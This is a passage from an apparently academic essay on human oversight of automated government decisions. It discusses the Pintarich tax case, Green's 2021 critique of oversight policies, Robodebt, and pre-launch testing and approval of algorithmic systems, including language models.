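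Justice Kerr disagreed. He asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. Without these tests, he argued, an agency could disown its own letters by claiming to have meant something else. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it for mistakes. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. Accountants Daily reports that the system did not let the officer change the text or the interest calculation, which makes his doubt more convincing. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Its commentator found the legal distinction of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

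The majority's rule protects human control in one sense, because software cannot accidentally use a power that parliament gave to people. But the taxpayer bore the cost of the error, although he could not have known what the officer was thinking. The rule could also harm people whom a program wrongly charges, because the agency might argue that if nobody went through a mental process, there is no decision for a court to review. *Deliberation and automation* examines this problem under Australia's judicial review statute and argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

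Some automated decisions may still count as decisions in law after this judgment. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue, and Kerr noted that some Australian statutes already treat a computer's output as the agency's decision. Legislatures elsewhere could avoid the problem by adopting similar provisions. The problem will become more pressing if AI agents send letters that no official has read.

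### Green's case against human oversight

Pintarich's officer was a trained person with full authority over the case, and he did not notice what the software had written. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such failures are predictable. He collected 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for American risk scores, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. (He is the Green of the experiment on bail and loans.)

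Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by machine. Green objects that these restrictions do not cover most of the controversial systems, in which a person already makes the final decision, and that an agency can avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Many of these documents let people ask for a human review, but only after the harm has occurred, and only if they know how to ask.

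Another fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion. Green replies that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, as most of the judges in Angelova's study did. The remaining seven required "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, though they suggested that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green cites evidence that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists after training.

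He also sees a contradiction in the approach. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the program's mistakes. A similar problem arose in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no reason to use a score if it may not change any sentence.

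Green's other main objection is that rules making staff the safeguard against a system's errors also make them the obvious people to punish for those errors. In one case, Detroit police arrested a man because facial-recognition software had misidentified him. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the software, and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

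### Would training, time and authority be enough?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions. Green himself treats whether oversight can improve as an open empirical question, and research since 2021 gives some support to the more hopeful view. Hospital treatment for children's injuries fell when child-protection teams could see a score, and a minority of judges improved on the algorithm.

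Training helps most when staff can check the output. A caseworker can learn to look up which date the program used, but no course will enable her to tell from a single file whether a score is right. Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias in some respects but could not eliminate it.

Extra time is useful if staff spend it on their own assessment. Studies that Green cites found that people used algorithms better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. In an office with 24 minutes for each file, this step would probably mean fewer cases a day.

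Officials who have formal authority to override a machine also need to be able to use it in practice. The Polish clerks were allowed to change a category but feared trouble with their superiors. Judges needed nobody's permission, but their overrides often made matters worse. Officials therefore also need to learn how their overrides turned out, and none of the laws in the table specifically guarantees this.

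Frequent disagreement with a program does not prove that human oversight is real, though some guidance treats it as proof. Suppose a program is right in 99 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer changes one result and a careless one changes none, so their records look almost identical. A reviewer who changes ten results at random looks the most independent but does the most harm, because at least nine of those results were correct. Regulators would learn more from testing whether reviewers catch deliberately inserted errors.

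These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, which is too general given how much the evidence differs between offices. They do less to weaken his practical conclusion that an agency should have to show its overseers can do the job before relying on them. They do not rebut the point about blame, because even excellent reviewers could make it easier for leaders to defend a system that the agency should never have bought.

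### Reviewing cases or controlling the design

Green proposes that agencies justify a system in a written report before they use it. They would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that experiments support the planned human oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way. Under Green's proposal, people should decide without the algorithm if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs much discretion, but too much human involvement may only add mistakes when a trustworthy algorithm handles a decision that needs little.

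Control over a program's design can achieve more than reviewing each case. Suppose an agency handles 50,000 reports of new jobs a year. Its manual counts from the first day of pay, but its program counts from the first day of work and wrongly marks 1,000 people as late. Caseworkers review every file, at 24 minutes each, and notice the wrong date in 30% of the affected cases. The review takes 20,000 hours and spares 300 people an undeserved penalty, but the other 700 still receive one.

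Now suppose the same caseworkers check a random sample of 400 files before the launch. About 2% of files contain the error and they notice it 30% of the time, so

chance of finding the error at least once = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)^400 ≈ 91%

This takes 160 hours, and if designers then correct the date, all 1,000 people are protected. The reviewers are no better at finding errors than before, but each error they find can now be corrected for everyone.

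A sample is likely to miss rare circumstances. If only five of the 50,000 claimants rely on a relative to read their letters, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 4%. These claimants need an official who can make an exception in their case. Agencies therefore need both kinds of control, because they address different errors.

Hardship exceptions can deal with rare cases only if someone learns the relevant fact. In 2021 the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, added a duty to the state's administrative procedure act that requires agencies using automatic systems to issue decisions to consider significant facts from the person concerned that the automatic process would miss. Federal law contains a matching duty. The duty is modest, but it corrects a specific weakness of rule-based systems, and for the late report it would mean that somebody has to read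 the claimant's letter.

A successful appeal helps one claimant and can also reveal an error that affects thousands. The unpublished tribunal decisions against Robodebt's income averaging mostly helped only the claimants who had appealed. An agency should have to check whether each successful appeal points to a fault in the software and, if it does, correct the earlier cases.

Auditors can find the cases of people who never appeal if they choose files at random and have the data they need. To test a system for ethnic bias, for example, an auditor may need data on people's ethnicity, and data-protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The AI Act contains a narrow permission to use it for detecting bias, which the 2026 amendments extended to organisations that merely use high-risk systems.

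Bovens and Zouridis's older proposals, such as parliamentary review and published decision trees, focus on how law is translated into software. If the benefits agency published its rule on dates, an adviser could notice the mistake before a client was penalised. Green's approach starts earlier, with whether the agency should use the system at all, and includes testing the people who will work with it.

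Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that it reduces errors, and it would be inconsistent to demand such evidence for human oversight but treat institutional oversight as proven without it. Elected bodies also depend on what officials tell them. The Robodebt proposal that went to a Cabinet committee left out the income averaging. A council can approve a system that harms a small minority, and few citizens have time to read technical reports. Green's requirement that agencies publish their evidence would help, because outsiders could challenge a claim that councillors had accepted.

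Publishing the rules is also harder for a language model than for simpler software. An agency can publish a decision tree, or a score's factors, weights, threshold and error rates, but a language model has no comparable list of rules. The agency can publish its instruction to the model, the model's version and the test results, but those results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. Approval of a language model before launch would therefore have to require the agency to repeat the tests after each update and to stop using the model if it fails them.
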